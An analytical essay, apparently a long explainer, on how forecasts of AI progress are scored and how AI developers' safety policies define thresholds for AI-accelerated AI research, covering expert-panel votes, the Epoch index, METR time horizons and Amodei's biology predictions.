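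Panelists also disagree about where AI stands today, and better information about 2040 would not settle that disagreement. In 2025, some thought AI had already reached level 7 and a few argued for level 8, while others placed it at level 5 or 6.

The institute told panelists that the question was "inherently subjective" and would not be resolved. It offered ten $200 prizes for thoughtful explanations. The percentages are a useful record of opinion, but no one can score them. To turn them into forecasts, the institute would have to promise a vote at the end of 2040 and ask panelists to predict the result.

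The panel's shorter-term forecasts can be scored, and one quickly began to look low. The same survey used a measure from METR, a group that tests AI systems, which rates the length of a software task by how long a skilled person would need to do it. The median expert expected the best model to complete 3.4-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR credited a model from Anthropic with 3 hours and 6 minutes.

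The next survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, was about dangers. One question was about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that leads to the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population. Officials could count the deaths, but someone would still have to judge whether AI had directly caused them.

### AGI by majority vote

The spring 2026 survey included a question that a panel is actually meant to settle. It asked for the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. A footnote in the institute's announcement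 instead describes the standard as beating "the top human performance", which is a higher bar.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that it will happen. If it does, the median expert put the chance at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

Those years apply only if the vote happens. Someone who held all of the median expert's views would give AGI a 20% chance by 2039 (0.80 × 0.25), 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, reaching 50% only in the late 2050s. A headline saying that experts expect AGI by 2050 therefore makes it sound closer than they think it is.

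The forecast years also include the time the panel takes to decide. A panelist who expects such a system in 2035 but thinks colleagues will need five years to accept it should answer 2040. Nobody knows who those colleagues will be, since the institute has planned surveys through 2028 and the panel that votes in 2050 would probably be a new one.

### A share of votes reported as a chance

An earlier question about a future vote led to an error in the panel's first report. Panelists read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. With slow progress, AI is a capable assistant that rarely solves difficult problems. With moderate progress, it can handle almost any freelance programming job of up to five days. With rapid progress, it can surpass the best people, write prize-worthy novels and compress years of research into months or even days.

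In December 2030, the institute will ask the panel which description fits best. In 2025, experts predicted what percentage of panelists would choose each one, and their answers averaged 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate. In November 2025, Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert saw a "23% chance" of the rapid scenario.

The experts had predicted a share of votes, though, and a share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that she will win the election. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat the choice as rapid or not rapid. The expected share of votes for "rapid" is then

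$$V = p\,v_R + (1-p)\,v_N$$

where *p* is the chance that progress is rapid, *v*ᵣ (written with a capital R in the formula) is the share who would vote "rapid" if it is, and *v*ₙ is the share who would do so if it isn't. Two people with very different beliefs can arrive at the same answer:

| | Chance of rapid progress | Votes for "rapid" if it happens | Votes for "rapid" if it doesn't | Expected share |
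|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 5% | 80% | 20% | 4% + 19% = 23% |
| Believer | 40% | 50% | 5% | 20% + 3% = 23% |

The sceptic doubts that progress will be rapid but expects a fifth of the panel to be easily impressed and say that it was. The believer thinks rapid progress is eight times as likely but expects half of the panel to deny it if it happens. Their forecasts of the panel's judgment are therefore similar, and anyone who reads those forecasts as probabilities of rapid progress will wrongly conclude that the two agree.

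The scoring rule also affects which answer a forecaster should give. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects "rapid" to get 90% of the votes if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. The institute scores predictions of this kind by their squared error, so the best answer is the expected vote share, 36%, rather than 23%. If it used the absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the vote share in the likelier case.

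The critics who found the error doubted that many panelists had worked any of this out. The question and its scenarios took up more than three pages, with no reminder at the end of what to predict. At least one superforecaster said afterwards that he had misread it. The reported 23% is probably a mix of predicted votes and personal probabilities, in unknown proportions.

By early December 2025 the institute had corrected its report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". The new wording describes the question accurately, but it can't fix the answers of anyone who misunderstood the question.

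The researchers defended asking about votes because they will be able to score those predictions in 2030, whereas people may never agree on which scenario came true. They also trust the panel more than any one member. One researcher imagined a stubborn panelist, Bob, who will say that progress was rapid whatever happens. Asking Bob to predict what his peers will say keeps his own view out of the answer, and researchers can reward him if he is right. The researchers added that several pieces of evidence supported each of their report's five main findings, and that this error had no large effect on those findings.

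That last point is fair, since only one of 18 questions was affected. The argument about Bob is weaker, because his single number still combines a view about AI with a view about his colleagues. One critic suggested asking panelists how likely they think each scenario is, how likely it is to get the most votes, and what share of the votes it would get if it came true. This would take longer, but the institute could score the predictions about votes and still learn what the experts believe about AI.

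### How slow is slow?

Another objection was that the slow scenario already assumed a lot. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and it can make a three-minute song that listeners would judge to be as good as one from a major label. Household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, though slowly and with occasional help. One critic put the chance of such capabilities by the end of 2030 at well below one in a thousand. There was no option for less progress than the slow scenario, and calling it "slow" could lead people to expect more than they otherwise would.

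The researchers replied that panelists only had to choose the closest match, so "slow" also covered anything slower. They agreed that their report should have made this clear. They said the question was not meant to explore extreme outcomes and that a longer survey would have produced worse answers. They also noted that some people held the opposite view, that the slow scenario had already come true.

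The reply deals with the missing option, but a large vote for "slow" in 2030 could now mean either impressive progress or hardly any. The critic's odds also look wrong now for programming. In May 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete software tasks of at least 16 hours about half the time. METR's tasks are tidier than many freelance jobs, and the estimate doesn't cover dishwashing robots. Still, a panelist in 2030 may well have to cast a single vote on a scenario that came true years earlier for software but not at all for housework.

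### Predicting what another group will say

Even a panel vote in 2030 comes too late to reward forecasters this year, but organisers can use reciprocal scoring to grade them within weeks. They ask two groups of skilled forecasters the same question, don't let the groups confer, and reward each person for coming close to the other group's median. If a forecaster says *x* and the other group's median is *m*, the penalty can be (*x* − *m*)².

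Forecasters don't know what the other group will say, but they know its members are skilled and have much the same evidence. Their best guess is therefore the answer that careful people would reach, which gives them a reason to work it out themselves. Unlike the panel's vote in 2030, the score doesn't depend on what happens in the world.

Ezra Karger, one of the researchers behind the expert panel, tested reciprocal scoring with three colleagues in 2021. On questions whose answers soon became known, people rewarded this way were about as accurate as people rewarded for being right. The institute later used the method for long-range questions in its 2022 tournament. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) list comparisons between forecasters as one of five kinds of evidence for identifying skilled forecasters when questions take years to resolve.

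The 2021 result is encouraging, but it comes from short-range questions, which skilled people often get nearly right. Nobody can yet run the same test on forecasts for 2040. If both groups share a blind spot, they will make the same mistake and still score very well.

The method also discourages people from using knowledge that the other group lacks. A forecaster might have good private reasons to give an event a 40% chance but expect the other group to say 10%. If the group does say 10%, she receives a penalty of 0.09 for answering honestly and no penalty for copying them.

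In 2004, Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed a method that protects minority views better. Panelists give their own answer and predict how everyone else will answer, and they earn a bonus for choosing an answer that proves more common than the group predicted. If panelists predict that 10% of the group will choose "rapid" and 25% do, those who chose it get a bonus of ln(0.25 / 0.10), or about 0.9. Asking for both answers also separates people's own views from their predictions about others, which the scenario question did not do. Murphy and colleagues had not settled on a method when they published their report.

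### When the panel's standards drift

A forecast made in 2025 about a vote in 2030 or 2050 assumes that the voters will use words in roughly the same way. Changes in the panel's membership are one threat to this assumption. The scenario question described the expert panel as 40% computer scientists and 10% economists. When the first report appeared, about five months after the panel's launch, the figures were 22% and 20%. The institute had promised to recruit a panel with the original mix if the composition changed "significantly", but didn't say how much change would count.

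This may not matter much, because the first surveys found only small differences between the professions. A bigger worry is that people get used to new technology and expect more of it. Suppose 55% of today's panel would call a certain future system AGI if they saw it now. If one in ten of those people has adopted a stricter standard by the time it arrives, the vote will be 49.5%, and the official date of AGI will move to a later year even though the system is the same. Standards can also fall, for instance if companies apply the term to every new product until people accept it.

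Reciprocal scoring can't detect either kind of drift. If both groups come to use "rapid" more loosely, they will still predict each other well, so their scores won't fall.

The institute tries to prevent drift by tying its definitions to 2025 benchmarks, such as the abilities of a professional or the literary standards of the time. This helps, but few panelists in 2050 will remember how good a top accountant was in 2025.

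Survey researchers have another remedy, called anchoring vignettes, in which people rate a few fixed cases alongside the real question each time. If the panel rated the internet's effect up to 2025 at 8.0 in one survey and 7.5 in a later one, that would suggest standards had risen by half a level, and researchers could adjust AI's score upwards. The same check would help show whether the rise between 2025 and 2026 came from panelists changing their minds about AI or about what counts as a level 8.

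### Language models as judges

The organisers could also keep the standard fixed by using a language model as the judge. They would give it the question, the resolution criteria and a file of evidence, and ask for a verdict. They could repeat this many times with the evidence in different orders to see whether the verdict changed. The institute already uses language models alongside people to judge panelists' written explanations, and keeps the criteria secret so that panelists can't tailor their explanations to them.

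In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4, used as a judge, agreed with human experts 85% of the time about which of two chatbot answers was better, leaving out ties. The experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. But when the researchers gave GPT-4 two answers of similar quality and then swapped their order, its verdict stayed the same only 65% of the time. GPT-4 is now old, but judging how far society has changed is a much larger task than comparing two answers, and there is no agreed set of correct verdicts to test a model against.

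The judge should be an old model, so that its standards don't drift from those of 2026. Someone could save a publicly downloadable model today, along with its exact instructions, and run it again in 2040. But its only information about the years in between would be what the organisers chose to show it, so whoever selected the evidence could largely determine the verdict.

A new model would know more about recent events, but it would have learned from text by people whose standards had changed, so its own standards could have changed too. Its developer might also have a stake in the answer, especially if the question is whether AI has become as important as agriculture. The organisers could give the same evidence to an old model, several new ones from competing companies and a human panel. If their verdicts differed, everyone would at least know how much the result depended on the choice of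 judge.

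## How AI developers measure years of AI progress

AI companies already use years of progress as a threshold for when they need stronger safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety policy that ties safeguards to how capable AI becomes, and each policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI development. These thresholds concern only progress in AI, which is much narrower than Schulman's century of progress.

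### Anthropic's doubling

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) stated its threshold in effective compute, which combines the computing power used to train a model with improvements that get more capability from the same computing power. AI would cross the threshold if it caused the effective compute of the world's most capable model to grow as much in one year as it did in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. The policy estimates in a footnote that in an average year computing power grew 4.2-fold, better algorithms multiplied effective compute by another 2.8, and improvements made after the main training run multiplied it by 3. Together these make about 35-fold growth a year, so two years of progress in one means 35², or roughly 1,000-fold.

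The last of the three figures was an informal guess. If the true value were 2 instead of 3, the baseline would be about 24-fold a year and the threshold about 550-fold.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the arithmetic in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* with the question of whether a model "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace of AI progress or researchers' productivity. Anthropic (2026) explained that it meant the pace of progress, and in April it changed the text to say so.

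The April version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also replaced the baseline with the rate of progress Anthropic would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions" to research. Progress had to be twice that rate, and it had to be plausible that automated research, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounted for a substantial part of the doubling.

A clairvoyant couldn't say what that rate would have been, for the same reason that she couldn't judge Schulman's baseline. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July and adds a second baseline that people can observe, the fastest pace sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. If *r* is the pace of progress, the requirement is

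$$r \ge 2 \times \max(r_{\text{without AI}},\; r_{\text{fastest before AI}})$$

Suppose progress has been running at 15 points a year on some index. Good ideas are getting scarce, so without AI it would fall to 7, but AI keeps it at 15. This would have met the first half of April's test, because 15 is more than twice 7, but it fails the July test, which requires 30. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of self-reinforcing improvement, and that a steady pace might simply continue. That aim is reasonable, but AI could account for more than half of a company's progress without the company reaching the July threshold.

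AI would also meet the policy's threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists AI self-improvement as one of three areas that OpenAI tracks. A model would reach the "critical" level if it matched a superhuman research scientist, or if it caused "a generational model improvement" in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". The post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* quotes this wording and objects that OpenAI never defines a generation or says how many months count as several.

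OpenAI's example of a fivefold speedup is the step from its o1 model to o3, "sped up to just 4 weeks", which implies a baseline of 20 weeks. But 14 weeks passed between the release of a preview of o1 and the announcement of o3, and 31 weeks passed between that preview and the release of o3. A fivefold speedup could therefore shorten the step to anywhere from three to six weeks, depending on which dates are used.

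The post also argues that the threshold comes too late. At five times the 2024 pace, 15 months of progress would happen in the three months before OpenAI could confirm that the speed-up had lasted long enough. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, had no such waiting period. Its example of a critical capability was a model that could find and verify a doubling of computing efficiency on its own.

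Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has moved from a numerical example to a qualitative threshold. In May 2024, it gave the example of AI that triples the pace of algorithmic progress. By September 2025, the threshold was that people had used AI to speed up development, and progress was "substantially accelerating" compared with earlier years as a result.

| Policy | Baseline | Speed-up | How long it must last | Who judges |
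|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Average pace from early 2018 to early 2024 | 2 times | A year, observed or projected | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The higher of the pace expected without AI's help and the fastest extended pace before it | 2 times | No minimum; Anthropic can act on the pace it expects | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Equivalent progress in 2024 | 5 times | "Several months" | OpenAI's leaders, advised by an internal safety group |
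| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Earlier years | "Substantially" | Not specified | Google DeepMind |

All three companies judge themselves. Anthropic has gone furthest towards outside review, but its policy requires a full review only when Anthropic both concludes that a model has crossed the threshold and removes important information from the public version of its risk report. If Anthropic wrongly concluded that a model was below the threshold, the requirement would not apply. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps to oversee Anthropic, can ask for a review in other cases.

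### Seventeen points on the Epoch index

Whether the pace of AI progress has doubled can depend on which earlier period it is compared with. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI compiles from many tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and has risen by about 15 a year since, so this gain is about double the earlier rate but close to the recent one.

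A gain of 17 points is about 1.1 years of progress at the recent pace and about 2.1 years at the earlier pace. The two models came out nearly 13 months apart, so the acceleration factor is either about 1.1 or about 2.

Measured this way, AI developers may already have made two years' worth of pre-2024 progress in one year. The speed-up began in 2024, probably too early for AI to have caused most of it. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of the company's code before February 2025. The speed-up more likely came from developers learning to train models to reason at length before answering, and spending far more on computing power. Anthropic's July wording accounts for this by including the faster pace in the baseline. If that baseline is 15 points a year, the threshold is 30 points a year.

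Epoch calculates the index by giving each model *m* a capability *C* and each test *b* a difficulty *D*, then looking for the values that best reproduce the published scores. The expected score is

$$p_{mb} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

where *α* is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. When a model's capability equals a test's difficulty, the formula gives 50%. The models don't all have to take the same tests, provided that their tests overlap. An old model and a new one can share no tests at all if models in between connect them.

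Epoch sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. These anchors are arbitrary, so percentages of the score mean nothing, and only the absolute version of "years of progress" makes sense here.

The points are equal steps only in the sense that ten more points multiply a model's odds on a given test by the same factor wherever it starts. A gain from 150 to 160 isn't necessarily as useful, or as hard to achieve, as one from 130 to 140. Replacing the formula above with a different but equally plausible curve would also stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others.

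Measurement error also makes the acceleration factor uncertain. If each score could be off by two points, the true gain is between 13 and 21 points. The acceleration factor is then between 0.8 and 1.3 relative to the recent pace, or between 1.5 and 2.4 relative to the earlier one. The error grows when a new model gets nearly everything right on most tests, because its score then depends on the few hard tests that are left.

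### From more code to faster progress

Companies have published figures on how much AI does for their researchers. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that the typical Anthropic engineer produced eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as two years earlier. OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every human workday by mid-August, according to Fortune (2026). By its own measures, OpenAI had also built an "automated research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction.

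None of these figures measures progress. Code can be needlessly long or solve the wrong problem, and agent-workdays measure how much work AI agents do, regardless of what it achieves. OpenAI's research workforce would in effect be 4.1 times as large if each agent-workday were as useful as a person's workday, and 1.3 times as large if each were a tenth as useful.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, uses a measure closer to what the safety policies are about. Its progress multiplier is the speed at which a company improves its algorithms with AI's help, divided by the speed without it. At a multiplier of 1.5, the company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would have made in a week and a half without AI.

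In the scenario, a company runs the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human programmer, each working at 30 times human speed, but the multiplier is only 4 because they soon run short of good ideas and of computing power to test them.

A multiplier of 2 wouldn't meet Anthropic's test either, because the multiplier applies only to algorithms, not to computing power. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each improve 3-fold a year, for a combined 9-fold. Doubling the rate of progress means a combined 81-fold improvement a year. If computing power still grows 3-fold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one, so the multiplier has to be 3.

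By the same reasoning, an eightfold rise in code might speed up AI progress only slightly. Suppose coding used to take 30% of researchers' time, and AI makes it eight times as fast but leaves their other work unchanged. A project then takes 0.70 + 0.30 / 8, or about 74%, of the time it did before, so researchers are 1.36 times as productive. If algorithmic progress depends equally on researchers and on computing power for experiments, it becomes about 1.16 times as fast (the square root of 1.36). If algorithms account for half of all AI progress, overall progress speeds up by about 8%.

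These shares are invented, and the result would be larger if easier coding let researchers try things they would not otherwise have attempted. But each step reduces the effect, which is why Anthropic notes in its policy that "doubling inputs does not necessarily double the rate of progress".

### How Anthropic applies its test

Anthropic looks for a doubling in the pace of AI progress partly by keeping its own version of the Epoch index. According to the summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal. Analysts split the history of scores at a chosen model, fit a straight line to each part, and divide the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio above 1 means progress has sped up.

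In the spring of 2026, Anthropic fitted a line through its eight leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6. The line rose 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview, which followed about two months after Opus 4.6, was 5.8 points above the line, or about five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out later but was less capable than Mythos Preview, was only 1.0 point above the line.

Whether a model passes a test for doubling can depend on where the history is split. Suppose Opus 4.6 was exactly on the line. Mythos Preview then gained about 8 points in two months, or roughly 48 a year, and the ratio is 3.6. If the split comes a year earlier, the later slope is about 19 points a year and the ratio is 1.4. Both slopes come from joining two points, which is cruder than Anthropic's fit.

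Even a clear bend in the line wouldn't show what caused it. Some outside observers thought Mythos Preview had jumped ahead mainly because it was a bigger model. If so, the gain could be a one-off, and later models might fall back towards the old trend.

Anthropic also relies on how its models perform in tests and what its staff report. In February 2026 it judged that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, which was then its lower threshold for AI research. It added that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than the company would like. In May Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 concluded that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. In July Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its researchers and did not cross the threshold for acceleration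 caused by AI.

The August 2026 risk report reached the same verdict, but SiliconANGLE quotes Anthropic as "less confident in this assessment" than before. AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, but the company didn't believe AI had doubled its pace, according to a news report carried by Webull. The company's most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning that newer models score too close to the maximum for the tests to measure further improvement.

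A saturated test can show that a model has reached a certain level, but not how far the model has gone beyond it. When tests can show less, the verdict depends more on the impressions of staff. But staff use the models every day, and a doubling of progress should be hard for them to miss entirely.

### What outsiders can check

The most detailed outside check so far was of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which the company argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that argument with access to some unpublished material and found that the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that was too small, with overly coarse answer options and poorly framed questions. In its summary of the survey, it had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility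 that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of any public report that the model had automated research in an important field. METR still judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate in an updated version of its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

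METR had good reason to distrust the survey. In its 2025 experiment, 16 experienced programmers did some tasks with AI tools and others without. The tools made them 19% slower, but the programmers thought the tools had made them 20% faster. AI tools have improved greatly since, so the 19% figure is out of date, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

Outsiders without special access can see models' release dates, public test scores and prices. They can't reproduce Anthropic's internal index, because most of its tests are private and its scores aren't comparable with Epoch's public ones. They also can't see how much of a model's improvement came from a larger training run. METR has had more access than most outsiders. For its first Frontier Risk Report, it used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with unpublished information about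 how the companies use them, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

Even full access wouldn't show how fast a company would have progressed without AI. The company could estimate part of this by choosing some research projects at random and doing them without AI, as in a drug trial. This would be slow and unpopular. When METR tried to repeat its experiment, it found many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay. The company's trial would also measure only how much AI speeds up individual projects. Estimating the pace of AI progress from that would require the kind of assumptions used in the coding example.

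### METR's hours

METR's time horizon, the length of task in human working time that a model completes half the time, is the best-known public alternative to the Epoch index. Because it has tended to grow by a constant percentage, the natural unit is the doubling:

$$Y = T \times \log_2 \frac{H_1}{H_0}$$

Here *H*₀ and *H*₁ are the horizons at the start and end, and *T* is the doubling time in years during the baseline period.

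Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about one hour in February 2025, and about 13 months later Mythos Preview had one of at least 16 hours, which is at least four doublings. In METR's original baseline, from 2019 to early 2025, horizons doubled every seven months. At that pace, four doublings are 28 months of progress, so the acceleration factor is about 2. Since 2024 horizons have doubled roughly every four months. At that pace, four doublings are 16 months of progress and the factor is about 1.2. These factors are similar to those from the Epoch index and depend on the baseline in the same way, partly because both measures rely heavily on tests of programming and reasoning.

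An hour is easier to picture than an index point, and a two-hour task is twice as long as a one-hour task. But an AI may need a very different improvement to go from one-hour to two-hour tasks than to go from one-month to two-month tasks. Month-long work usually involves other people, changing goals and late feedback, while METR's tasks mostly have a clear goal that a computer can check.

Measurements of long horizons are also unreliable because METR has few tasks that would take a person more than a working day, and it had to estimate the human time for many of those. Once a model completes most of the tasks, the task length at which it would succeed half the time is near or beyond the longest task in the set, so METR has to extend a curve to find it.

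Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person eight hours, and its odds of success halve whenever the length of a task doubles. If it completes seven of the ten, its horizon, the task length at which it would succeed half the time, is 8 × 7/3, or about 19 hours. With eight successes the horizon is 32 hours, and with nine it is 72. Two more successes therefore add nearly two doublings, or more than half a year of progress at the recent pace.

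METR considers horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* recommends halting when an independent body finds that a model's horizon has passed two months. This threshold improves on OpenAI's by naming a measure and an outside judge. But two months of full-time work is about 350 hours, more than 20 times the longest horizon METR can now measure reliably. The horizon also measures only what AI can do, so it can't show whether AI caused any acceleration.

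### Whether a speed-up would sustain itself

Anthropic's threshold also requires that continuing the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. One doubling of the pace doesn't guarantee that. A company might automate its coding, progress twice as fast for a year, and then slow down as the remaining problems get harder.

Economists and AI researchers study this with a simple model. Suppose AI does all the research, and the number of chips stays fixed. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But each further improvement takes more research than the last. Let *ρ* be the number of times software efficiency doubles whenever total research effort doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes longer or shorter than the one before it by a factor of

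$$\frac{T_{\text{next}}}{T_{\text{last}}} = 2^{\,1/\rho \,-\, 1}$$

If *ρ* is 1.25 and the first doubling takes six months, the next three take about 5.2, 4.5 and 4.0 months, so progress keeps accelerating. If *ρ* is 0.8, they take about 7.1, 8.5 and 10.1 months, and the acceleration fades even though AI does all the work. The threshold between these outcomes is a *ρ* of 1. In 2024 Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated *ρ* for several kinds of software, including chess programs, and got results both above and below 1.

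The model leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments. If progress depends equally on researchers and on experiments, doubling the number of AI researchers raises research output by only about 40%, and the exponent becomes 1/*ρ* − 1/2. With *ρ* at 1.25, each doubling then takes longer than the one before, with the first taking six months and the second 7.4. For the acceleration to continue, *ρ* would have to exceed 2. More chips would help, but companies can't build factories and power stations as quickly as they can copy software. No AI company publishes the data needed to tell which version is closer to the truth, which would show how much faster algorithms improve when a company adds AI researchers but no chips.

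## Converting a claim into a set of questions

No single index, statistic or vote can settle a claim about progress in general. A forecaster can instead write a question set: several precise questions that together stand in for the broad claim, with a rule for combining the answers. The steps go in this order:

1. Fix the condition, if the claim has one, and the date the clock starts.
2. Choose the baseline.
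3. Choose several measures.
4. Compute a threshold for each measure.
5. Write the rule that combines the answers.
6. Name the data sources and the judge.
7. Add early indicators.
8. State probabilities.

Setting the baseline before the thresholds gives some protection against cheating, whether deliberate or accidental. Someone who sets the thresholds first can then pick a baseline that makes the claim come out true.

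### Amodei's compressed century

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicted that AI would let biologists make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. That implies an acceleration factor between 5 (50 years in 10) and 20 (100 years in 5). He also wrote that AI could speed up major discoveries "at least 10x", which would rule out the part of that range below 10. In January 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Hilariously Claims AI Will Double Human Lifespans Within a Decade*, he spoke of 100 years of progress in 5 or 10 years, a factor of 10 to 20.

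Amodei argues that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of all progress in biology. Most are new tools, such as CRISPR gene editing. He thinks a shortage of talent limits these discoveries more than a shortage of time or money, because the same few people keep making them and often could have made them earlier. Biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria for about 25 years before anyone turned it into a tool. He imagines AI doing everything a biologist does, including choosing experiments and directing people or robots to run them. He doubts that a century of progress could fit into a single year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

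Amodei also names specific outcomes. Medicine would prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, cut cancer deaths and new cases by 95% or more, prevent Alzheimer's, and prevent or cure most genetic disease. Treatments for diabetes, heart disease and most other ailments would improve. People would control their weight, appearance and reproduction, and the human lifespan would double to 150 years. Amodei expects this list to be wrong in its details, so one miss shouldn't refute the claim. But if most of these outcomes failed to occur, it would be hard to defend the claim of a century of progress.

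### Starting the clock

Amodei's forecast period starts when "powerful AI" exists. He means AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do whatever a person can do remotely through a computer, and can work alone for days or weeks. Millions of copies would run at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought such AI could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

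A clairvoyant would have to ask what "smarter" means. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, tried to repair the definition in autumn 2025, because Anthropic had said that March that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* converts the forecast into three tests. Powerful AI should be able to automate:

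- virtually all AI research and development, at least about as fast as people would have done it
- virtually all the remote work in scientific research at any one company or laboratory, for most of them in most relevant fields
- the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, though computing power might limit how many it does at once

Greenblatt would call Anthropic's forecast false if AI clearly can't do any of the three at the start of July 2027. He put his own chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at 6%. He guessed that Anthropic meant about 50%, since it wrote "we expect" in some statements and "could" in others. His rule doesn't cover partial success, such as AI that can run AI research in July 2027 but can't run a biology laboratory.

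He also wanted evidence before 2027, so he worked out what 2026 would look like if Anthropic were right. He took the *AI 2027* scenario, squeezed its remaining events into about 60% of the time, and wrote down checkpoints.

| Date | Engineering tasks that AI usually completes | Speed-up of AI companies' research engineers |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | One day of human work | 1.8 times |
| June 2026 | Two weeks | Almost 3 times |
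| September 2026 | Many months | About 5 times |
| December 2026 | Virtually all research engineering | Full automation |

Greenblatt himself expected December 2026 to look like the March row. Before comparing METR's time horizons with the checkpoints, he halves them to allow for real tasks inside an AI company being harder. The factor of two is his guess. METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and found a horizon of at least 16 hours, which becomes at least 8 hours, or one working day, after halving. So AI reached the first checkpoint for task length roughly on time, and about nine months before Greenblatt expected.

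The later checkpoints are harder to judge. Two weeks of work is 80 hours, or 160 hours on METR's scale, which is ten times the longest horizon METR can measure reliably. Anthropic's statement in July that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its researchers suggests that AI has fallen behind the aggressive schedule. Its August judgement that AI had not doubled the pace of progress is weaker evidence of this, because Greenblatt estimates that even making engineers ten times faster might speed up AI progress by only 70%. As of October 2026, nobody has shown that AI passes any of the three tests, and the forecast has almost nine months left.

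Greenblatt wrote down in advance how the results would change his mind, which may be the most useful part of the Redwood Research post. If AI met the June checkpoint, he would raise his 6% estimate to about 15% and give even odds of powerful AI by the start of 2031. If progress landed between his expectation and the aggressive schedule, he would move his own dates earlier and think Anthropic should move its dates later, since the two started on opposite sides of the result.

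For the biology claim, the second test is the best way to set the start date. The count could begin on the 1 January after a named panel first finds that AI passes the test, and the forecast could be void if that hasn't happened by the end of 2045. The choice of start date can change the verdict. If biology completes fifty years of progress nine years after one proposed start and twelve years after another, the claim passes only if the first date is used. Weaker AI may also make some of the easier discoveries before the count begins, so it would help to publish a second count from a fixed date, such as January 2025.

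### Choosing the baseline

Amodei's baseline is what human biologists would have achieved without AI, which nobody will observe. He suggests three substitutes: the record of the twentieth century, the trend of the first two decades of the twenty-first, or the progress that "10 CRISPRs and 50 CAR-Ts" would bring. (CAR-T therapies reprogram immune cells to attack cancer.) A century of progress in American life expectancy means 30 extra years under the first substitute and about 8 under the second.

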